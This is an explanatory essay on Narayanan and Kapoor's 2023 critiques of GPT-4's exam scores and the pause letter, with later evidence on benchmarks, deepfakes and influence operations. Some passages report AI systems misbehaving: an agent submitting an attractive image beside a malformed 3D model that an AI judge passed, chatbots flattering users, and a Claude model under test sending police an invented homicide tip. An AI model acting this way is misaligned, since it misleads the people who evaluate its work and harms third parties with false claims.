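# Narayanan and Kapoor's AI Snake Oil critique of the 2023 alarm about AGI

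## What were Narayanan and Kapoor responding to in March 2023?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who were at Princeton University in 2023, write a newsletter about what artificial intelligence can and cannot do. In March 2023 they published two posts in it about the reaction to GPT-4, a language model OpenAI had just released. They were sceptical of that spring's alarm about artificial general intelligence. In one post they argued that GPT-4's high marks on professional exams were poor evidence of what it could do at work. In the other they criticised an open letter that asked AI companies to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months.

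Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks, though definitions vary and researchers have not agreed on a test for it. The Future of Life Institute, the non-profit organisation behind the open letter, set a fairly high bar in *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter* (2023), which described systems "competitive with humanity's best at almost any task". Much of the alarm concerned existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. Much of the evidence for how close such systems were came from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks, such as an exam for lawyers, that developers use to score and compare AI models.

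### The authors and the newsletter

Narayanan is a professor of computer science who has directed Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. According to AI Snake Oil's *About us* page, he led a project that uncovered how companies collect and use personal information, and his work was among the first to show that machine learning picks up cultural stereotypes. Kapoor, a former software engineer at Facebook, was Narayanan's doctoral student and completed the degree in July 2026. The two had studied "leakage" in scientific research, where a model's test data overlaps with its training data, making the model look more accurate than it is. They suspected the same problem in GPT-4's exam results.

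The newsletter, first called AI Snake Oil, grew out of Narayanan's critique of products sold as AI. VentureBeat reported that the critique, whose verdict was "It does not and cannot work", spread quickly online. The newsletter's early targets were mostly vendors and the journalists who repeated their claims. Narayanan and Kapoor's list of posts on *AI hype* starts in September 2022 and includes a checklist of eighteen pitfalls for reporters and a post about a tool that Toronto used, with bad results, to predict when a public beach would be safe. On 1 March 2023, two weeks before GPT-4 came out, they wrote about companies that claim to predict the future with AI and fail.

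Narayanan and Kapoor criticized language models but also saw uses for them. In the title of their December 2022 post on ChatGPT, they called it a "bullshit generator" but said it could be "amazingly useful". They took "bullshit" from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used it for speech meant to persuade without regard for truth. Princeton University Press published their book *AI Snake Oil* in 2024, as Spike (2024) noted in *Professor Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor Explain AI*. In September 2025 they renamed the newsletter AI as Normal Technology. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) explains the change as a shift in focus from AI's present and near-term effects to its medium-term future.

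### From GPT-4 to the reply

OpenAI announced GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. In the announcement, which Simon Willison's Weblog (2023) quoted that day, OpenAI described the model as "less capable than humans in many real-world scenarios" while showing "human-level performance on various professional and academic benchmarks". The most widely repeated result was from a simulated bar exam, the licensing test for American lawyers, on which OpenAI reported a score around the top tenth of test takers.

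Narayanan and Kapoor responded within about nine days, in *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks*. The post was online by roughly 23 March, since a reader's comment on it at AI as Normal Technology linked to a paper that Microsoft researchers had released "in the last 20 hours". "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence", by Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues, was a long report of early experiments with GPT-4. Some readers took it to mean that GPT-4 was already an AGI. A sceptical researcher wrote in The Conversation that this was "certainly not true" by the definitions of AGI he knew. He acknowledged that the paper had added to the furore and that scientists are no more immune to groupthink than anyone else.

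The open letter is dated 22 March, the day Bubeck and colleagues submitted their paper, but it became public about a week later. Stein-Perlman (2023), in *FLI open letter*, shared the text on a discussion forum early on 29 March, and Fortune (2023) counted over 1,100 signatures the same day. The institute had planned to release the letter a little later, but somebody shared it on social media first, and pranksters added names before the organisers could check them. The false signatories included Xi Jinping and Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*.

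Narayanan and Kapoor's reply, *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*, also appeared on 29 March. In it, they put the number of signatures on the letter at "over 1,000". A reader commented below the reply that it, the letter and an article by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who wanted much more than a pause, had all appeared "today".

Narayanan and Kapoor wrote their reply in a day, responding only to the text of the letter. The institute later published its answers to common objections, including the charges of hype and of ignoring present harms, on 31 March, and its policy recommendations on 12 April. Those documents included some of what Narayanan and Kapoor had found missing from the letter.

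### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute works on what it calls extreme large-scale risks from technology. Its co-founders include the physicist Max Tegmark and the Skype co-creator Jaan Tallinn, and the Musk Foundation has been a major donor. The institute's staff wrote the letter in consultation with others, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, who both signed it. Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the historian Yuval Noah Harari also signed.

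The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) argues that AI systems with "human-competitive intelligence" can pose profound risks to society, and that current systems are becoming "human-competitive at general tasks". It says the companies building them are in a race, and that nobody, including the builders, can understand or reliably control the results. It argues that "unelected tech leaders" should not make decisions of this size, and that developers should build powerful systems only once there is good reason to think the effects will be positive and the risks manageable. It therefore calls on all AI labs to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, publicly and in a way that others can verify. If the labs could not arrange this quickly, governments should impose a moratorium.

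Between the premises and the request stand four questions, which became the most quoted part of the letter and the frame for Narayanan and Kapoor's reply. They ask whether we should

- let machines flood information channels with "propaganda and untruth";
- automate away all jobs, "including the fulfilling ones";
- develop nonhuman minds that might in time "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us";
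- risk losing control of our civilization.

The body of the letter does not use the words "existential risk" or "extinction". But the footnotes cite Joseph Carlsmith's "Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?", among other works, and the letter's last two questions are hard to read as being about anything else.

Besides the pause, the institute wanted labs and independent experts to spend the six months writing shared safety protocols, with outside experts auditing compliance, so that systems following them would be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". In the letter, it also called on developers to work with policymakers on regulators dedicated to AI, tracking of highly capable systems and large pools of computing power, watermarking to tell synthetic material from real, auditing and certification, liability for harm that AI causes, public funding for safety research, and institutions able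 to cope with economic and political disruption. Little in this list depends on a belief in runaway machines. Liability and auditing would apply just as well to a chatbot that gives bad medical advice, so the letter is less purely futurist than its four questions suggest.

The open letter did not define "more powerful than GPT-4". In later answers, the Future of Life Institute proposed using the total computation in a training run as a proxy, with the pause applying above a threshold it did not specify.

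Narayanan and Kapoor thought the letter's weak point was its claim about current systems. Its footnote for "human-competitive at general tasks" cites Microsoft's "Sparks" paper and OpenAI's own technical report on GPT-4. Both cover only GPT-4, which OpenAI built, and Microsoft had invested heavily in OpenAI. That does not make the findings false, but a letter meant to restrain the AI companies took its central factual premise from the leading company and its main backer. The letter also overstated OpenAI's claim. OpenAI had claimed human-level performance on certain benchmarks and expressly denied it for many real-world situations, but the letter referred to "general tasks" and left out the denial.

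A defender of the letter could fairly reply that it uses the word "becoming", and that the case for a pause depends more on where the technology was heading than on what GPT-4 could do in March 2023. The institute made roughly this argument, writing that AI systems were growing ever more powerful and that "we don't know their upper bound". If that is the argument, criticizing the exam scores weakens the evidence for the trend but doesn't settle whether the trend is real.

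People kept signing the letter after the reply. Reuters reported more than 1,800 signatures on 31 March in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. The Future of Life Institute counted 27,565 on 5 May, and its web page for the letter later showed more than 31,000. These counts are a better guide to how widely the worry spread than to what exactly people were worried about. The institute itself said that signatories did not all agree with it "a hundred percent", and they included Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims made for language models, and the economist Daron Acemoglu.

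### Who disagreed with whom

The most visible side that spring wanted a pause or something stronger. The letter's signatories asked for six months. Yudkowsky thought this far too little and called for an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, because he believed a superhumanly intelligent AI built by anything like current methods would probably kill everyone. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and whose research the letter cites, stood by the letter for a more modest reason. He told Reuters that it is sensible to consider events that look unlikely but would be devastating.

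A different group held that the harms worth acting on had already arrived. Its best-known members were Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the risks of large language models. The institute had put their paper first in the letter's list of supporting research, but on 31 March they publicly rejected the letter. Their response, *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, was published by the DAIR institute, a research organisation that Gebru founded. In it, they attributed the harms of "so-called AI" to "the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems" and asked regulators to concentrate on transparency, accountability and preventing exploitative labour practices. They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, including watermarking, which they had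 proposed in 2021. But Fox Business, in *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, quoted their view that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these.

They also objected to the citation itself. Gebru wrote, in a post that ForkLog reproduced, that one of the paper's main points was that claiming human-competitive intelligence for language models is among the biggest harms associated with them. Tegmark told Reuters in defence that citing someone implies only that they endorse the sentence in question, not the whole letter. This doesn't help him much, because that sentence is about "AI systems with human-competitive intelligence", the phrase Gebru objected to.

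Shiri Dori-Hacohen of the University of Connecticut, another researcher cited in the letter, is harder to classify. Her paper was about existential threats such as nuclear war and climate change, but she argued that present-day AI could already make them worse. "AI does not need to reach human-level intelligence to exacerbate those risks," she told Reuters.

Others saw little cause for alarm of any kind. T-invariant's *Fear of the Stochastic Parrot* argued that the letter's threats were too vague to fear seriously, that there was no realistic scenario in which language models enslave humanity, and that fakes and a changing labour market were poor reasons to drop everything when the world also faced covid and war. LeCun did not endorse the letter either, and his signature on it was forged. *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI*, an essay of 30 March, opposed the pause even though it accepted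 that the letter had correctly identified several risks. It objected that a halt defined by GPT-4 would mainly give OpenAI's competitors time to catch up.

Any such sorting is crude. In *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023), Luke Thorburn and his co-authors describe how the quarrel over the letter became one between two stereotyped camps, one worried about present social harms and the other about future uncontrollable AI. They argue that many people hold combinations of opinions that fit neither camp, and suggest that the main real difference is how likely each side thinks AI is to escape human control.

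Narayanan and Kapoor's views were closest to those of Bender and her Stochastic Parrots co-authors. At the end of their reply to the letter, Narayanan and Kapoor recommended that paper and Bender's comments on the letter. Narayanan also told reporters, in a quote Techdirt repeated, that the letter's hype "makes it harder to tackle real, occurring AI harms". The pair wrote more warmly about the technology, though. The DAIR statement refers to "so-called AI", while their exam post says "GPT-4 is genuinely exciting" and suggests that it could take over tedious, low-stakes work. They agreed with the letter that misinformation, effects on work and safety were three of the main risks of AI, and they accepted the need to think about its long-term impact.

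Narayanan and Kapoor make three main claims against the alarm. First, exams written for people are the wrong way to measure what a language model can do in a profession. Second, the pause letter wrongly focuses on speculative forms of misinformation, job loss and safety failures instead of the forms that already hurt people. Third, the companies' hype and the critics' alarm both rest on the assumption that these systems are far more powerful than the evidence shows, so warnings based on that assumption can help the companies they are aimed at.

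## What did GPT-4's professional-exam scores show?

OpenAI tested GPT-4 on more than thirty exams and coding tests written for people, ranging from biology for students finishing school to wine theory for sommeliers. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which the pause letter cited, reports a score of 298 out of 400 on the Uniform Bar Exam, a bar exam used by many American states. OpenAI put that score at about the 90th percentile. GPT-4's predecessor, GPT-3.5, had scored around the 10th.

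In their post at AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor called the exam results "the wrong answer to the wrong question". GPT-4 may have seen the exam questions during training, which could have made the answer wrong. They considered the wrong question the bigger problem, because even an uncontaminated score would be weak evidence of how well a model can do a lawyer's or doctor's actual work.

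### Had GPT-4 seen the questions?

Training data is contaminated when it includes test questions or close variants of them, so that a model's score partly reflects memory. The best evidence of contamination in GPT-4 came from Codeforces, a website that hosts programming contests. Horace He, an engineer, reported that GPT-4 solved ten out of ten easy problems from before 2021 and none out of ten recent ones. GPT-4's training data ended in September 2021. Narayanan and Kapoor then tested it on easy problems from different dates in 2021. It regularly solved those from before 5 September but solved none from after 12 September. Contest problems don't become much harder in a week, so memory is by far the more likely explanation. Given only a problem's title, GPT-4 also produced a link to its contest, with the round number off by one, even though it had no internet access.

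As the post acknowledges, none of this affects the Codeforces result that OpenAI published, which used ten recent contests and gave GPT-4 a rating below the 5th percentile. The experiment shows that GPT-4 could memorise test problems, but not how much memory helped it with law or medicine. Narayanan and Kapoor knew of no clean way to sort the questions in those fields by date, so they looked for indirect signs. Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher, had fooled ChatGPT by changing details in a business-school question, though the changes would not have fooled a person. But she had tested GPT-3.5, and a reader commented below the post that GPT-4 got her version right every time.

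OpenAI had run its own check for contamination, which worked as follows:

1. Remove all spaces and symbols from the exam question and from the training data, leaving only letters and digits.
2. Pick three random strings of 50 characters from the question, or take the whole question if it is shorter than that.
3. Search the training data for an exact copy of any of the three.
4. If there is one, count the question as contaminated, drop it and score the exam again.

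OpenAI then reported the lower of the two scores. It found no contamination in the bar exam. It found contamination in 39% of the questions on the LSAT, the law-school admission test, but GPT-4 scored higher with those questions removed.

Narayanan and Kapoor called this method "superficial and sloppy" because it would miss a question whose names and numbers had changed. Suppose the training data includes a bar exam question, but with different names, dates and prices. If every 40-character stretch of the question includes a change, so does every 50-character string, and none of the three strings the check picks will have an exact match.

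The objection is weaker for light edits. Changing one digit in the middle of that question affects only 50 of the 351 strings. The check misses the copy only if all three randomly chosen strings include that digit, and the chance of that is (50/351)³, or about 0.3%. If the edits affect four strings in five, the check misses the question about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). OpenAI's method therefore finds near-verbatim copies reliably but often misses thorough rewrites. Narayanan and Kapoor suggested comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent what a passage means, because a reworded question would still have an embedding close to the original's. They admitted that nobody has an objective rule for how close two embeddings must be to count as a match.

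The bar exam result is the most famous, and one of the harder ones to challenge on grounds of contamination. OpenAI's collaborators at Casetext, a legal software company, and Stanford's CodeX centre ran the test, and Narayanan and Kapoor inferred in a footnote that the exam was probably a fresh one. That may concede too much, because Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, describes the multiple-choice questions as official ones that the bar examiners had already released. Martínez bought a set from an authorised reseller to repeat the test. Questions that cost money are less likely to end up in training data, but these weren't new. The collaborators said there was no contamination, but *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025) points out that outsiders cannot verify this.

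Narayanan and Kapoor made a similar concession about medicine in an update to the post, noting that Microsoft and OpenAI had tested GPT-4 on paywalled questions for the American medical licensing exam, which made memorisation less likely. The researchers also acknowledged that doing well on a benchmark is different from being useful in a clinic, though they did not test GPT-4 in one.

### Why an exam can work for people and fail for a model

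Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what its users think it measures. Narayanan and Kapoor drew on Emily Bender's argument that tests designed for humans lack construct validity when a machine takes them.

A professional exam tests a small part of the job, and examiners assume that people who pass can do the rest. This is reasonable for people, because someone who can answer two hundred multiple-choice questions about law has usually spent years reading and arguing about cases, and will use the abilities gained that way with clients. A language model has been trained on far more text than anyone could read, including many questions similar to any new one on the exam. Narayanan and Kapoor argued that it can therefore manage with "a much shallower level of reasoning". Such a model would do well on the next exam but might still do badly with a new technology or court ruling,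 where it has little to draw on.

The difference also makes the two objections harder to separate. Bar exam questions are more like each other than like a lawyer's daily work, so training on old ones could lead us to overestimate a model's usefulness even if the test repeated none of them.

The bar exam makes this worse because it tests subject knowledge much more than practical skill, and language models are best at recalling written knowledge. People take the exam without books, but Martínez observes that GPT-4 in effect takes it with the books open, because its training distilled so much text into the model. The exam also covers general legal principles rather than the law of any actual state, so even a human's high score is an imperfect guide to how well that person would practice law.

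Some of OpenAI's own figures fit this objection. GPT-4 scored at about the 99th percentile on the verbal part of the GRE, an admission test for graduate schools, but only at the 54th on the writing part, the same as GPT-3.5. On two American school mathematics contests, it scored between the 45th and 66th percentiles in the one for older pupils and between the 6th and 12th in the one for younger pupils. OpenAI warned that the contest percentiles were rough. Still, a teacher would be puzzled by a pupil with such uneven marks and would hesitate to use one of them to predict the others.

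The scores may have been a fair guide to whether GPT-4 was better than GPT-3.5. GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 on most of the exams, and when OpenAI asked people to compare the two models' answers to 5,214 ordinary requests, they preferred GPT-4's on 70.2%. But the scores were a bad guide to how either model compared with a professional, though OpenAI presented them as one and many readers took them that way.

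### Was it really the 90th percentile?

A percentile depends on the comparison group. The organisation that writes the Uniform Bar Exam does not publish percentiles, and OpenAI did not explain where its figure came from. Martínez found that it roughly matched a chart for the February sitting of the Illinois bar exam. Most people who sit the exam in February have already failed it in July, and they score much lower than first-time candidates. Martínez kept GPT-4's reported score of 298 and changed the comparison group:

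| Compared with | Whole exam | Essays only |
|---|---|---|
| February candidates in Illinois | about 90th percentile | about 69th |
| July candidates in Illinois | about 68th | about 48th |
| First-time candidates | about 62nd | about 42nd |
| Candidates who passed | about 48th | about 15th |

The July figures come from a published chart. For the last two rows, Martínez had to estimate the spread of scores, assuming they follow a bell curve with an average of 287.6 for first-timers, about ten points below GPT-4's score. He reports the 48th percentile in his abstract but the 45th in his detailed results. Either way, GPT-4 did slightly worse than the typical person who goes on to become a lawyer, and much worse on the essays, the part closest to legal work.

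Martínez also doubted the essay marks. Daniel Katz and colleagues ran the exam, and some of them, all trained lawyers, graded GPT-4's essays by comparing them with good answers published by the state of Maryland. These graders had no official marking guide and no training as bar examiners, and at first they knew which answers were GPT-4's. Katz and colleagues had already accepted in their paper that such grading involves "inherent variability", but argued that the model answers and the use of several reviewers made it unlikely that an error would be large enough to change a pass into a fail. Martínez agrees that GPT-4 passed, since its score of 298 is 28 points above the usual threshold. Katz and colleagues mentioned the percentile only in passing, in a footnote to an early draft.

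On the multiple-choice half, Martínez reproduced the original result almost exactly: GPT-4 got 75.6% of the questions right, compared with 75.7% originally. But its score varied with the prompt, from 70.9% when it was simply asked to answer the question to 79.5% when it was given worked examples. Among people who passed, those scores fall at the 48th and 82nd percentiles, so it is hard to say where GPT-4 really ranks among lawyers.

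This dispute is separate from the one about validity. Narayanan and Kapoor's main objection, that the test is unsuitable, would stand even if the 90th percentile had been right. Someone who trusts the bar exam as a measure of lawyers should find even the 48th percentile remarkable for a machine.

### What happened when people measured real work?

Narayanan and Kapoor called for tests on the tasks that professionals actually do and, above all, for studies of professionals doing their jobs with AI's help. They cited two promising early studies, one of programmers using GitHub Copilot and one of writers using ChatGPT. They also wanted close observation before more numbers. Microsoft had reported that 40% of the code Copilot users submitted was AI-generated and unmodified, but that figure didn't show how much of it was routine code that programmers would otherwise have copied and pasted.

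*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) offers a much better measure of whole tasks. It collects 240 projects in fields including animation, architecture, product design and data analysis, most of them bought from freelancers who had already done the work for pay. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. An AI agent, meaning a model that can use software and carry out many steps by itself, gets the client's brief and files. Human evaluators then compare its work with the professional's and judge whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The researchers withheld 230 of the projects from the public to keep them out of models' training data. Dan Hendrycks, one of the senior authors, had defended the pause letter, so the test is hardly an attempt by sceptics to make AI look bad.

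In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects, or about six in 240. Models far stronger than GPT-4, which would have done very well on the bar exam, failed at nearly all the projects. This is strong evidence against reading the 2023 exam scores as a forecast of automation.

The number then rose quickly. Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8% in the Center for AI Safety's 2026 update, *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November with *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The results table on Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page gives the model 41.3%, about double the 20.8% of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Some of the rise since 2025 may come from better test conditions, since the Center's update gave each agent up to 24 hours, more than thirty professional applications and a second agent to criticise its drafts.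 But GPT-5.5 scored only 6.3% with that support, so the models themselves must account for much of the improvement.

Two findings from the Center for AI Safety are relevant to the 2023 argument. First, agents did no worse on projects that had taken people longer. A model could make digital art in minutes that takes a person hours, but it could not transcribe music, which a skilled person can do quickly. This is the construct-validity problem again, since what is hard for people is a poor guide to what is hard for a model. Second, when the Center tried replacing its human judges with an AI judge, the AI passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people had passed 6.25%. In one of them, GPT-5.5 had submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom from an image generator alongside a crude, malformed 3D model. A judge had to open the 3D file to notice this.

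The index leaves out physical work and projects that involve talking to a client, which make up a large part of many professions. It also tests agents working alone, so a score of 41.3% doesn't measure how much faster or better a designer works with an agent's help, which was the post's main question. Mazeika and colleagues mention another benchmark on which models came near human level at writing, web searches and administrative tasks. They take that result as a sign that AI could help workers a good deal, but not as evidence that it could finish whole projects.

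Narayanan and Kapoor have also built tests themselves. Their CRUX project gives agents long tasks outside the controlled settings of ordinary benchmarks. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) argues that such benchmarks sacrifice construct validity for convenience. In one study, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished AI papers, so the agents could not have memorised the findings. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and further money for computing. The papers' authors then reviewed what the agents wrote, as they would for a leading conference.

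They rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had handled all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, which most of the collaborators surveyed beforehand had not expected, but their judgement was poor. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both dropped their most ambitious ideas after small, weak experiments, and when AI reviewers criticised the drafts, they added caveats instead of rethinking the research. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in much the same ways on one of the two questions.

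Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with a checkable answer and on open-ended ones. The distinction matters most for forecasts of recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces more capable AI. But the evidence for a growing chasm is thin, because CRUX has studied two papers at one point in time, which isn't enough to show a trend. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers and had already answered the same questions their own way, limits that the newsletter's summary, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, acknowledges. Opus 4.8 is also no longer among the leading models. It scored 8.3% on the Remote Labor Index, about a fifth of Fable 5.2's result. Scores on that index have risen about sixteenfold in thirteen months, even though its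 tasks have no checkable answer and people must judge whether a client would accept the work. Commissioned work is not research, however, because the client has already decided what the problem is. If there is a chasm, it probably lies around choosing problems and knowing when an approach has failed, which is a narrower category than all tasks without a checkable answer.

### Was replacing professionals "far-fetched"?

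The post makes two claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that exam scores were poor evidence of what GPT-4 could do in a profession. That was right in 2023, and later progress can't make it wrong. The 2.5% result strongly supports it, as does the trouble the index's makers had finding any substitute for human judgement of finished work.

The other claim is that "the idea that ChatGPT can replace professionals remains far-fetched". This doesn't follow from the first. If the bar exam is uninformative, discarding the score leaves us not knowing how capable the model is. Narayanan and Kapoor separately argued from history that automation had eliminated only one of the 270 jobs in the 1950 American census, the elevator operator. That is a good reason to doubt that whole occupations will vanish, but an occupation can lose much of its work and still appear in the census.

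"Far-fetched" was a fair description of ChatGPT in March 2023, but it has proved a poor guide to the next few years, at least for freelance work that a client can specify in a brief and judge on delivery. An agent that matches the professional on two in five such projects doesn't replace the professional, who can still do the other three and talk to the client, but it does give the client a reason to try the agent first.

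## Was the pause letter misleading about AI's dangers?

In their reply at AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor contrasted three dangers they took from the pause letter, each "a speculative, futuristic risk", with three harms they said had already begun.

| Subject | The danger they called speculative | The harm they called real |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Propagandists flood the internet with machine-written lies | People rely on false output that nobody meant as a lie |
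| Work | AI makes all jobs obsolete | Companies gain power over workers and use their work without paying |
| Safety | Humanity loses control of its future | Attackers get data out of AI tools or hijack them |

They also overstated their case by writing that the letter ignored the harms in the right-hand column. Besides the pause, its signatories wanted developers to make existing systems "more accurate, safe, interpretable, transparent" and wanted liability for harm that AI causes. In its FAQ two days later, the Future of Life Institute listed discrimination, misinformation, concentrated economic power and damage to workers among the harms that AI was already causing. But none of the letter's four questions mentions anything that had already happened, so it is fair to criticize the letter's emphasis.

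Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who welcomed the letter, disliked the same four questions for nearly the opposite reason. Narayanan and Kapoor wanted less about the far future, while he would have kept the existential risk and dropped the jobs. In *On the FLI AI-Risk Open Letter* (2023), he argued that the questions combined two worries that called for very different responses. Propaganda and lost jobs are problems for a society that still governs itself, while machines that displace humanity would end that society. He was confident that the institute had combined the two on purpose, because a pause in training was the only readily available step that could prepare for both.

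### Disinformation or careless reliance?

Narayanan and Kapoor doubted that language models would cause a flood of propaganda, because writing a lie is easier than getting it to people who might believe it. Models capable of writing propaganda had been freely available for a while, but Narayanan and Kapoor had seen no prominent campaign that used one. They also thought the fear served AI companies' interests, since OpenAI had cited it as one reason for disclosing so little about GPT-4.

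Narayanan and Kapoor worried more about automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated systems. A language model produces plausible sentences whether or not they are true, and a busy reader may not check. CNET, a technology news site, used an automated tool to draft 77 financial advice articles and later found errors in 41 of them. They also mentioned a viral story about a dog that survived because ChatGPT got the diagnosis right, and pointed out that we don't hear about the cases where it got one wrong. The CNET figure comes from one publisher, and it would be more informative if compared with the error rate of articles written by people.

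The 2024 elections were a good test of the argument about distribution because many commentators expected a wave of deepfakes (realistic fake images, recordings or videos made with AI). In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, Narayanan and Kapoor went through every case in WIRED's worldwide database. They judged whether each was meant to deceive and, for those that were, estimated what a similar fake would have cost without AI.

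Narayanan and Kapoor found no intent to deceive in 39 of the 78 cases. A candidate with laryngitis used a clone of his own voice to talk to voters, and Venezuelan journalists used AI presenters to avoid government reprisals. In the other 39, a photo editor or voice actor could have made similar content for a few hundred dollars at most. A competent impersonator could have recorded the phone call in which a copy of President Biden's voice told people not to vote in the New Hampshire primary, for example. Narayanan and Kapoor also cited the News Literacy Project, which found that "cheap fakes", made by ordinary editing or staging, were seven times as common in the American campaign as AI-generated content. Their explanation was that people look for claims that fit what they already believe, so a crude fake is good enough for partisans and even a polished one rarely converts opponents.

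This is better evidence about individual fakes than about mass-produced ones, which were the reason for the alarm. A few hundred dollars per recording is cheap for one fake but expensive for ten thousand, each addressed to a different listener. The database also contains only cases that somebody noticed. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged that it might have many gaps, and mentioned a similar list with 133 entries.

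Other researchers have disputed the explanation. *Generative Propaganda* (2025) found that influencers and political consultants make their use of AI obvious, or use it to promote someone, because deception could get them sued or damage their reputations. It also found that whether content spreads depends largely on social context, and contrasted these findings with Narayanan and Kapoor's emphasis on cost and distribution. If fear of the consequences deters deception, it should deter a foreign intelligence service much less than a consultant who needs future clients.

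Experiments on persuasion cast some doubt on the argument from demand. According to 404 Media's *Scientists Are Increasingly Worried AI Will Sway Elections*, a study in Nature found that chatbots could move people towards a candidate more effectively than video or television advertisements. A study in Science found that chatbots optimised for persuasion may also make more false claims. Distribution remains a problem for most propagandists, who still have to find people willing to talk to such a chatbot, but it would not be a problem for a company that already runs a popular one.

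For some time, OpenAI's own investigations supported Narayanan and Kapoor. Ben Nimmo, who investigates influence operations at OpenAI, said in a report carried by Michigan Public (2024) that propagandists without a credible way of reaching people were struggling even with AI's help. The two campaigns in OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations* (2026) were more successful. In one, Russian operators ran a fake research centre in Latin America, staffed by local people who apparently did not know whom they worked for. Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the operators used ChatGPT to make fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, and that some of their false claims spread widely enough to draw fact-checks and official denials. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT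 Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), OpenAI rated this operation five on a six-step scale of how far an operation spreads, and it was the first OpenAI had disrupted at that level.

AI contributed less to the high rating than it might seem. The Russians used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to their superiors, in which they took credit for events they had not caused. Most of the research centre's published material seems to have been the honest work of its employees. The operators' greatest success, by their own account, began with an email that a person could have written without AI in 2003. They posed as a Peruvian education authority and persuaded schools to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a wartime nationalist whom many Poles revile. One such event did take place, and a report of it in Poland provoked a Polish member of the European Parliament.

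The Iranian campaign is harder to reconcile with the post. Its operators invented seven journalists, used ChatGPT to polish their articles and pitches, and placed nearly 100 pieces in about a dozen outlets, one of which had almost two million Facebook followers. Their social media comments attracted little attention. In *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that an Iranian operation would have struggled much more with this a few years earlier, because AI made the writing authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish. Distribution was still the hard part, as Narayanan and Kapoor had argued, but good prose got the Iranians past the editors who controlled it, so making writing easier can make distribution easier too.

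None of this shows that many people changed their minds. DiResta (2026) concludes in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* that AI can improve both the quantity and the quality of foreign influence campaigns, but that their effect on public opinion remains in question. Dale Leal (2026) reported in *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* that there were more than 200 AI-made advertisements in the 2026 American midterm campaign, but their effect was unknown at the time. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that the use of AI to manipulate elections had "not materialized", which is still defensible if manipulating an election means swinging its result.

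Unintended false output has continued to cause harm, though in forms the post did not describe. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that chatbots' flattery of users, and the delusions it seems to have encouraged in some of them, had surprised most observers. AI systems can also now act on their own false statements. In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model under test had sent Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved homicide through an online form. Finding and reporting the mistake took two months, a delay the police called "unacceptable".

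### The end of all jobs or a shift of power?

Narayanan and Kapoor expected AI tools to shift power from workers to a few companies rather than end all jobs. Developers of image generators had used artists' pictures without credit or payment, and workers who filtered toxic content for ChatGPT had earned less than $2 an hour. They argued that a pause would help neither group, because the models that had harmed them were already being sold. They suggested taxing AI companies to fund the arts, and feared that a "feel-good" pause would distract from such options.

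The best reply is that these two dangers are hard to separate. An employer gains power over an illustrator when software can do part of the illustrator's work, and gains more as the software improves. More capable models could therefore make the shift of power worse even if they don't end all jobs. A government could also tax the companies and restrict their training runs at the same time. In *The Pause Letter*, the Future of Life Institute's defence of the letter a year later, Aguirre (2024) described the danger in terms close to the post's. Aguirre warned that automation could leave millions economically powerless and concentrate power in "a few unelected individuals".

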